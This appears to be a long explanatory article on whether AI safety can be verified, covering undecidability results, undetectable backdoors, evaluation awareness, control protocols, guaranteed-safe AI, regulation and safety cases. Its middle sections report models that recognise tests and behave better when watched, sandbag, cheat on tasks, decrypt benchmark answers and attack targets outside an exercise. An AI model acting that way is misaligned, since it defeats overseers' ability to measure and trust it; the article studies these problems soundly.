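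Computer scientists have studied the same question for Boolean circuits, which are fixed, loop-free arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates that turn input bits into output bits. One pass through a network that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits is such a computation. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to circuits, because a checker can try every input. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), by Boaz Barak and colleagues, proposed a smaller-scale version of the theorem that might apply to them.

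The Black-Box Hypothesis says that if a fast algorithm can decide a semantic property of circuits by reading the circuit, then a fast algorithm can also decide it by running the circuit on chosen inputs, knowing only an upper limit on the circuit's size. "Fast" here means polynomial time, and the algorithms may use randomness and occasionally err. If the hypothesis is true, a semantic property that is infeasible to decide by running the circuit in this way is also infeasible to decide by reading it.

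"Outputs 1 on at least one input" is a semantic property that takes 2<sup>n</sup> tests to decide in the worst case, where n is now the number of input bits. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) points out that replacing the black box with the circuit itself turns this into circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete. If P equals NP, a fast algorithm can solve it by reading the circuit, while no fast algorithm can solve it by testing alone, so the hypothesis would be false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem.

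Barak and colleagues refuted a broader form of the hypothesis, in which the algorithm only has to distinguish two particular kinds of circuit and may give any answer about the rest. Their refutation assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

Suppose a program has two parts and contains two long secret numbers, a and b. The first part outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0. The second part takes the text of any program, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Another program has the same second part, but its first part always outputs 0. Someone who has the text of one of these programs can give its first part to its second part and tell which program it is by whether the output is 1. Someone who can only run the programs would have to guess a or b to find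 any difference between them. A circuit can't take such a long text as input, so Barak and colleagues needed one-way functions to extend the argument to circuits.

The original hypothesis, which requires the right answer about every circuit, was still open in 2017. That year, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and colleagues examined in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* what would follow if it were false. They considered properties that a circuit can gain or lose when its output changes on any one of a great many inputs. For example, a circuit that always outputs 0 has the property "never outputs 1", but would lose it if its output changed on any single input. They proved that if a fast algorithm could decide such a property by reading circuits, circuit satisfiability could be solved much faster than by trying every input. They conjectured that the hypothesis is false exactly when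 circuit satisfiability is easy.

*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* continues a different proposal by Borchert and Stephan, who focus on counting properties. These depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1. A ban is a counting property because it requires that number to be zero.

These are worst-case results, and a particular circuit may be easy to read. If the system with one bad input compares its input with a stored 128-bit number, an engineer who reads the circuit will find that number without running any tests. But cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a model can have behaviour that no efficient inspection will reveal, even to someone with all its weights.

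### Removing a flaw without finding it

An operator can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it. For example, anyone can make the Goldbach program safe by deleting one instruction. A trained network has no such instruction, but if its correct outputs follow a simple rule, the operator can sometimes avoid the flaw by changing how they query the network.

Suppose a model is meant to multiply whole numbers from 0 to 100 by 3, with results starting again from 0 after 100. It is correct for every input except one, and the operator doesn't know which. The operator wants the answer for 70, which is the bad input. Instead of asking for it directly, they pick a random number, such as 12, and ask the model about 82 (70 + 12) and 12. The correct answers are 44 (3 × 82 = 246, less 2 × 101) and 36. The difference is 8, which is the correct answer for 70.

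This works because 3 times 82 minus 3 times 12 equals 3 times 70. Each question is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so each has a 1 in 101 chance of being the bad one. The result is wrong at most about 2% of the time, whichever answer the operator wants. If they do this with three random numbers and take the majority answer, the risk falls to about 0.1%, even though they never learn which input was bad.

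Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to trained models in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They proved that an operator can remove even undetectable flaws if the correct outputs are close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. This condition depends on the task, not the model, so an attacker who built the model can't prevent the repair. But the condition is hard to meet. The method doesn't carry over to a chatbot, because nobody knows a rule for calculating the right reply to one message from the replies to two random ones.

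### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently because an input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it can distort results. A model may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging) or appear more cooperative than it is in ordinary use.

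Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions a possible test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did this for OpenAI's o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. During one part of o3's training, the share of samples in which its reasoning identified an alignment test as a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That part was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. Reasoning about grading or oversight was much rarer in real traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies, though these came from different models.

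The rates at which models detect tests have since risen. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a report in The Decoder. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives figures from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and from OpenAI. Apollo put Astra in six artificial situations, and OpenAI measured the rate in its replayed Codex tasks.

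| Setting | Model | Share of samples in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed Codex tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original Codex tasks | Various | 0.76% |

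Other companies' models also recognise tests. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

A model may mention that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. Researchers can check whether it does by changing the model's internal activity and observing its behaviour, which requires white-box access. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests.

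Testers can also change the input. peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on a single task.

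Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted their scores substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models whose reasoning most often misidentified the purpose.

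Sometimes evaluators can't tell whether a result overstates or understates a model's risk. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, these runs are weak evidence that it would attack real ones. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

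The 3/n formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but recognises 41.1% of them as tests, and its behaviour in those shows nothing about ordinary use. If the remaining 5,890 are a fair sample, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.05%. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit. Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and testing lasted only three days.

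This calculation also assumes that the written reasoning reveals every case of recognition. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% late in its capability training to 2.7% in the released version, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing this reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not yet have a method for distinguishing these explanations.

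### Trained models and the diagonal program

A model that recognises tests resembles the program G in Turing's proof, because the behaviour of each depends on a checker. G runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A model that behaves well when its input contains some sign of a test, and badly otherwise, will pass every test that contains the sign.

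The resemblance is limited, because G contains the complete checker and runs it exactly, so it has the verdict before it acts and defeats the checker every time. A trained model has no copy of the evaluators' procedure, and the evaluators may not even have decided what to test when training ends. The model can only respond to clues, such as an implausible file or a tool that returns inconsistent data. These clues are unreliable, so the model can be wrong about whether it is being tested and what would count as passing. Fable 5.2 still cheated 7% of the time with the added line stating that it was in a benchmark, and the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied often misjudged what a test was for.

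Turing's proof also depends on the checker coming first, so that someone can build G to defeat that particular checker. When evaluators test a finished model, the model comes first, so they can study how it recognises tests and write new ones without those clues. Replaying real conversations is one way to do this. Williams and colleagues found that their replays triggered far less evaluation awareness than traditional tests and about as much as real traffic. For the Codex tasks, OpenAI gave another model both the original and Astra's replay and asked which was real. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

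Evaluators may lose this advantage when the developer trains the next model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and improve their models' scores on them, which may favour models that reason about oversight. A model with internet access can also look up published tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

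## What researchers have concluded about AI safety

Some researchers have concluded from Rice's theorem and related results that nobody can contain an advanced AI system or ever know that it is safe. Others accept the same theorems and try to design systems that people can prove something useful about.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, make the best-known pessimistic argument, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They treat a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as its input and acts on the world. Their argument has three premises:

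1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They prove this with the program "run M, then harm humans".
2. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans.
3. Containing a superintelligence means stopping it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and letting it act otherwise.

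They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The first premise is correct. The third defines containment so strictly that a control system fails if it ever blocks a harmless action. In the ordinary sense, a control system that blocks every harmful action contains the machine, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the benefits of superintelligence, but many options lie between complete isolation and a control system that never blocks anything harmless.

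The second premise doesn't connect the first to the conclusion. A program could simulate whatever Turing machine it receives and then output the number of steps the machine took. This program can simulate every Turing machine, but it is plainly harmless because its text never uses the harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proof, where they assume that running M can't hurt anyone because M is isolated from the outside world.

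*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that designers need a proof about one system, not a method for all systems. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers can also write their program to be easier to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. CSER answers that engineers could build a highly capable AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for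 choosing particular ones.

The answer that designers only have to deal with one program fits the agents of 2026 less well than the systems of 2021. Coding agents write and run programs in general-purpose languages, and their users want them to. An agent that runs any program in its prompt is a single, fixed program, yet no algorithm can determine for every prompt whether the agent will open the safe, so this answer is not enough.

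Designers can still get a guarantee by running the agent's code in an environment where a forbidden operation is impossible, or by accepting only programs that come with a proof of safety. Designers then don't need to predict what the agent will write, but the agent can't do legitimate work that needs the forbidden operation or that nobody can prove safe.

Many developers use weaker arrangements, such as AI-control protocols, in which a trusted model audits or rewrites code from an untrusted one. Pérez-Acle notes that the guarantees of these protocols are empirical. He also points out that a trained classifier that predicts whether code is safe is a fast checker, so it must make a mistake or abstain on some program of about its own size.

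CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. It rebuts a supposed proof that safety proofs are impossible, but proving that a capable system is safe may still be too hard.

### Systems that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system meets a given requirement. They conclude that developers should start from parts they have proved correct, combine them only in ways that preserve the proven properties, and guarantee that the whole system halts. *Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper in 2025.

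Melo and colleagues assume that a program, the judge, is available to decide whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If a model always halts and its inputs are L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and give every output to the judge. They acknowledge that this may be infeasible, and suggest designing systems so that a check takes around 2<sup>80</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Even if each input took only one step, a computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need two weeks to try every 80-bit input, and 80 bits hold fewer than five tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000.

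Safety is undecidable even for programs that halt on every input, unless the inputs also have a maximum length. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteeing halting also makes other properties decidable, but this requires limiting input length too.

They also propose running the judge on each output as the model produces it, and replacing any rejected output with a harmless default, as an easier method. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, without anyone having to analyse the model. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, which checks one output at a time. Melo and colleagues point out that if software runs the model in a loop, as an agent, the loop may never end, and checking single outputs does not cover what the whole loop does. A step counter would make the loop halt but would not prevent a series of acceptable outputs from adding up to an unacceptable result.

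*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that in one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

A system that runs a finite sequence of components, each proved to halt, will also halt. But it may be unsafe even if each component is proved safe on its own. Suppose two components always halt. One can read a secret file but can't publish anything, and the other publishes any text it receives but can't read files. The combination also halts, but it can leak the secret, which neither component can do alone. To rule out the leak, the developer has to prove something about what passes between the components, for example that the first never sends the second anything derived from the file. Melo and colleagues require operations that preserve the property being proved, but they show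 how to do this only for halting and for simple constraints on outputs, such as keeping a number between 0 and 1.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal argues that no checker can be sound, complete and fast, where "fast" means running in polynomial time. In this argument, a sound and complete checker can't be fast because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard and verifying systems that can carry out any computation is undecidable. A sound and fast checker can't be complete because it has time to query a system on only a limited number of inputs, and some unsafe system would give the same answers as the system being checked on all of them.

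If P and NP differ, the NP-hardness argument is correct for ReLU networks and is enough to establish the conclusion on its own. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models are not Turing complete, because they have fixed context and limited precision, so NP-hardness is the result that applies to them. It is a worst-case result, so a sound and fast checker might still accept the network a developer wants to use.

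The half about queries holds only if the checker can do nothing but query, but the paper defines a checker as receiving the system itself. In the paper's threshold example, a checker that reads the stored number is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal also holds that this half would stand even if P equalled NP. But in that case a fast algorithm could read the weights of any ReLU network and determine whether any input in a given region causes a violation.

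Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then used interval bounds to try to prove that it did. The proof succeeded for a box covering 49% of the region. For the whole region, the method could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this shortfall as confirmation of the gap that the theorem predicts. However, 32 neurons divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each of them, so a complete verifier could quickly settle whether the output is at least 0.5 throughout the region. The experiment therefore shows only how loose interval bounds are.

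The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the faulty half. Agarwal asks anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs the claim covers, and what lies outside it.

### All finite sizes

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because they are finite. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita tries to answer this objection with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. The complete record of a computation that halts is a finite structure, since it has finitely many steps and tape cells. For any Turing machine M, one can write a logical sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite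 structure exactly when M never halts. No procedure can identify every machine that never halts, so no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

Gumbau Mezquita uses the structures to represent hardware configurations. The paper acknowledges that exhaustive search can determine safety for any one configuration, though the search may be infeasible. It concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, and presents this as a reply to Melo and colleagues.

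"All possible" includes machines with more memory than there are atoms in the universe. If the developer sets any upper limit on size, only finitely many configurations remain and the problem is decidable again. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself might next turn into a configuration nobody has checked. But an operator can set the limit in advance and refuse to run anything larger, since software can block a new version from starting.

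The paper also has a theorem about self-modification, in which a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. For certain rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it and its successor have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). According to the paper, this means that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can forecast whether its successor will be.

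This inference fails in the paper's own example, where "safe" means that a program stops on every input. The rule produces a successor that runs forever on every input except possibly 0, so the successor is never safe. If someone already knows that the original program is safe, the forecast is always "no", and an algorithm can give that answer without examining the program. The question in the theorem is undecidable only because it includes programs whose current safety is unknown.

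Gumbau Mezquita makes a sounder practical point about timing. Verification takes time, so if a modified system starts to act before the check is complete, it runs uncertified in the meantime. An operator can avoid this by keeping the old version in service until the check is done, though this slows updates.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task. But to teach a model a safety rule, they need examples that cover it completely, and to produce those examples they would have to know the rule in every context, which is what they couldn't do.

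Examples can lead to a rule that holds in every case even if they don't cover every case. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers from examples. An automated tool studied the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark acknowledges that addition is a toy example, and nobody has done this for a rule like "avoid harm".

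Yao supports the paradox with five mathematical arguments. One is that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible settings, so training would almost never find one. This is not true of all networks. One counterexample is the small network max(0, wx + b), with x between −1 and 1, which counts as safe if its output never exceeds 4. With w = 2 and b = 1, the largest output is 3, and it is at most 3.2 for any w between 1.9 and 2.1 and any b between 0.9 and 1.1. The safe settings therefore include a region with positive area.

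In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the paper's safety threshold of 1%. A random sample would almost certainly contain no such policies if they had measure zero, yet Yao presents the simulation as support for the measure-zero result.

Another of the five arguments is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even if the requirement tolerates a small error rate. The proof covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate a system could have. If a system takes n input bits, all equally likely, that rate is one wrong input in 2<sup>n</sup>. A smaller tolerance therefore allows no errors, and the result is the same as the one for perfect safety. Yao says that the hard range includes an error rate of one in a billion, which society might demand of a high-impact system. By this count, that is true only for systems with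 at most 29 input bits, which have at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test every one. For larger systems, the theorem does not cover a tolerance of one in a billion, and a sufficiently large random sample can provide evidence about whether a system meets it.

### Proof and evidence

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that safety testing can at best provide an illusion of safety. He reasons that a language model can face endlessly many situations, while researchers can test it in only a few, and that infinitely many possible goals, some good and some bad, fit the same test results.

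Arvan compares two functions. One is "tell humans the truth", and the other is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Everything a model did before that date was consistent with both, so he argues that no research could have distinguished them in time.

That date has passed, and anyone can repeat the argument with a later one. But a model learns the date only from its input, so a tester can give it a false date and see what it does. Testers can't do the same with power over humanity, because they can only simulate it and a model may recognise the simulation. This is the strongest part of Arvan's argument, and it resembles the problem with models that recognise tests.

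No finite set of tests proves that a model will always behave well, but tests still provide evidence. The same limit applies in medicine and bridge building, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations. A drug that was safe in 10,000 patients might harm everyone who takes it next year, but doctors still learn something from the trial. Similarly, if a model has no failures in a random sample of uses, that sets a likely upper limit on its failure rate for uses of that kind. The result is much weaker evidence about situations unlike those in the sample, such as control over critical infrastructure.

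Arvan thinks AI will behave adequately only under the kinds of pressure that work on people, applied through police, military and social practices. But anyone who expects those practices to keep working as a remedy is also relying on past behaviour that fits infinitely many hypotheses about the future.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agree that testing is insufficient for the most dangerous systems, but think proofs could provide the missing assurance. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For an AI that balances a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to each command, and the specification might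 set a maximum probability of a blackout.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only what an AI outputs, such as whether it ever sends a deletion command. To prove that the AI never destroys a customer's data, the verifier also needs a model of the cloud storage that holds the data. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications that hold in every possible world, and so need no world model, rank highest.

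Rice's theorem does not rule out using a verifier to certify AI behaviour, because the verifier doesn't have to settle every case. It can also check the AI's proposed action or plan while treating the AI itself as a black box. An operator who carries out only plans with a valid proof will reject some safe plans, as is usual with sound verification methods.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program for checking proofs can be written in a few hundred lines of code, however hard the proofs were to find. A simple checker can therefore supervise a much more capable system if that system has to supply the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor, but this assumes that the supervisor must work out the other system's behaviour unaided.

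In 2024, finding the proofs was a major obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software required a lot of highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. Since then, Alpöge has used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein has checked the proof's roughly 17 million lines of Lean by computer. But unlike a mathematical proof, which starts from a statement that mathematicians agree on, a proof about a power grid starts from a model and a specification that might be wrong.

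### Objections to world models and specifications

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in a comment that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability.

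Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be correct.

A world model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an error probability of one in a million per step, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The formula also requires a trustworthy value of ε, which no one can prove from inside the model.

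They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an agent can succeed by noticing and correcting its mistakes, just as a driver can cross a city without predicting the traffic. A verifier that must approve a plan in advance needs more accurate predictions. The agent's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can audit. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

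People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model specify a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier prove the plan safe for all of them. If the range is wide enough to be trustworthy, though, it may include behaviour so unlikely or extreme that the verifier can't prove any useful plan safe. Interval bounds on a neural network have the same drawback.

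In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. How much biological knowledge a guarantee requires depends on what it covers. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the synthesiser only has to refuse sequences on a list, the proof is about comparing text, but a guarantee that it will refuse every sequence that could harm people requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body.

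Writing the specification is difficult even with a good world model. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they don't know how to formalise "never gives harmful advice", and that an easily measured substitute may stop reflecting harm once an AI optimises for it. Having AI write the specification doesn't remove the difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal requirements usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning, so a verifier may prove something that nobody intended. The survey found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and useful all at once.

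### The programme in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, including ways to build large systems from smaller verified components. The largest test of the idea is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a gatekeeper that checks its proposals.

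In November 2025, the agency cancelled the programme's £18 million plan to train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The money went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

The programme's larger aim has changed too. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now focuses on using AI to build verified software, hardware and control systems that make society more resilient. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

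The first applications of ARIA's programme are in cybersecurity. Its page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools of this kind, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that they are no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A verified firewall can block an attack written by an AI, but the firewall's proof does not cover that AI.

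## What developers and regulators ask evaluations to show

A company that wants to release an AI agent can make four kinds of claim about it. Suppose the agent must never delete a customer's database without permission.

| Claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers observed no failure | In 10,000 test sessions, the agent never deleted a database without permission | An accurate record of the tests |
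| The agent passed a test | It did so in no more than five of 10,000 sessions, a limit the company had set beforehand | The same record, and the limit |
| The behaviour will hold in use | In customers' hands, it will do so in at most one session in 3,000 | The record, and an argument that the tests resemble real use |
| Failure is impossible | No input will ever make it do so | A proof |

Anyone with the test record can check the first two claims, because they concern only what happened in the tests. The pass mark here allows five failures, so passing can mean less than having no failures. A claim about use is a prediction, and 10,000 sessions without a failure support it only if they are representative of how customers will use the system.

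Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mostly makes claims about what testers observed, such as that no action in the replayed Codex tasks received a monitor's highest severity rating. The upper limit that OpenAI calculated from this result also applies to use if future tasks resemble the replayed ones. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 before its release were explicit claims about use, and anyone with the later figures could check them.

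### The rules and bills

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, because these models could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider must identify the "systemic risks" of its model, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable before putting the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the analysis covers how likely and how severe each harm would be.

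This is a claim about use. The provider itself decides what risk is acceptable, although it must justify its criteria. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the provider also needs a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for the chance that someone will get around its safeguards.

The code requires a provider to add safeguards and repeat the assessment if the risks "are not determined to be acceptable". This condition covers risks that nobody has managed to assess as well as those the provider has found to be too high.

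The phrase "conclusively ruled out" comes closest to a requirement to prove that harm is impossible, but it appears in an exemption. Providers will often have to use the best available methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider might be able to do that when a model has no means of causing the harm, but is unlikely to when the question is whether a general-purpose chatbot could help someone plan an attack.

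Several rules in the United States concern what the developer does more than what the model does. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would impose a similar duty. Its July version would require the framework to cover risk thresholds, the security of the model's weights, incident response, and deployment decisions, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework without learning whether the model is safe, and a weak framework is easier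 to follow.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate also requires a plan recommending "certification procedures" based on the test data. Certification here means official approval, not a mathematical certificate.

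Senate negotiators have since proposed a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such a duty normally requires reasonable precautions, so a company could fulfil it and still release a model that fails.

The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives outlined in November 2026, would set requirements for the models themselves. Representative Celeste Maloy said developers should be able "to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or external deployment. A developer would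 therefore claim that its model had passed a test, and how much that meant would depend on the standards.

None of these rules or bills requires a developer to prove that failure is impossible.

### Safety cases

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for it, evidence for each step of the argument, and a list of conditions that would defeat it. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers have since proposed them for AI.

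In an invented example modelled on the PocketOS deletion, a company wants to use a coding agent for six months. It claims that the agent will not delete the production database during that time unless an employee confirms the deletion. This claim covers one act in one deployment for a fixed period.

The argument is that the agent can reach the cloud provider only through a gateway, a small program that holds the only key with permission to delete storage. The gateway forwards a deletion command only after an employee has confirmed it on a separate device. Whatever the model outputs, it can't delete the database alone. The company has four pieces of evidence:

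- a machine-checked proof that the gateway never forwards a deletion command without a confirmation;
- the provider's list of active keys, which shows that no other key can delete storage;
- network settings that block every other route from the agent to the provider;
- a report from a red team that spent two weeks in control of the agent's output and couldn't delete the database.

The argument would fail if someone created another key that can delete storage, if the provider added a deletion command that the gateway doesn't recognise, if the agent gained access to the confirmation device, or if employees started confirming requests without reading them. If the company learns that any of these has happened, it has to stop the agent until it has repaired the argument.

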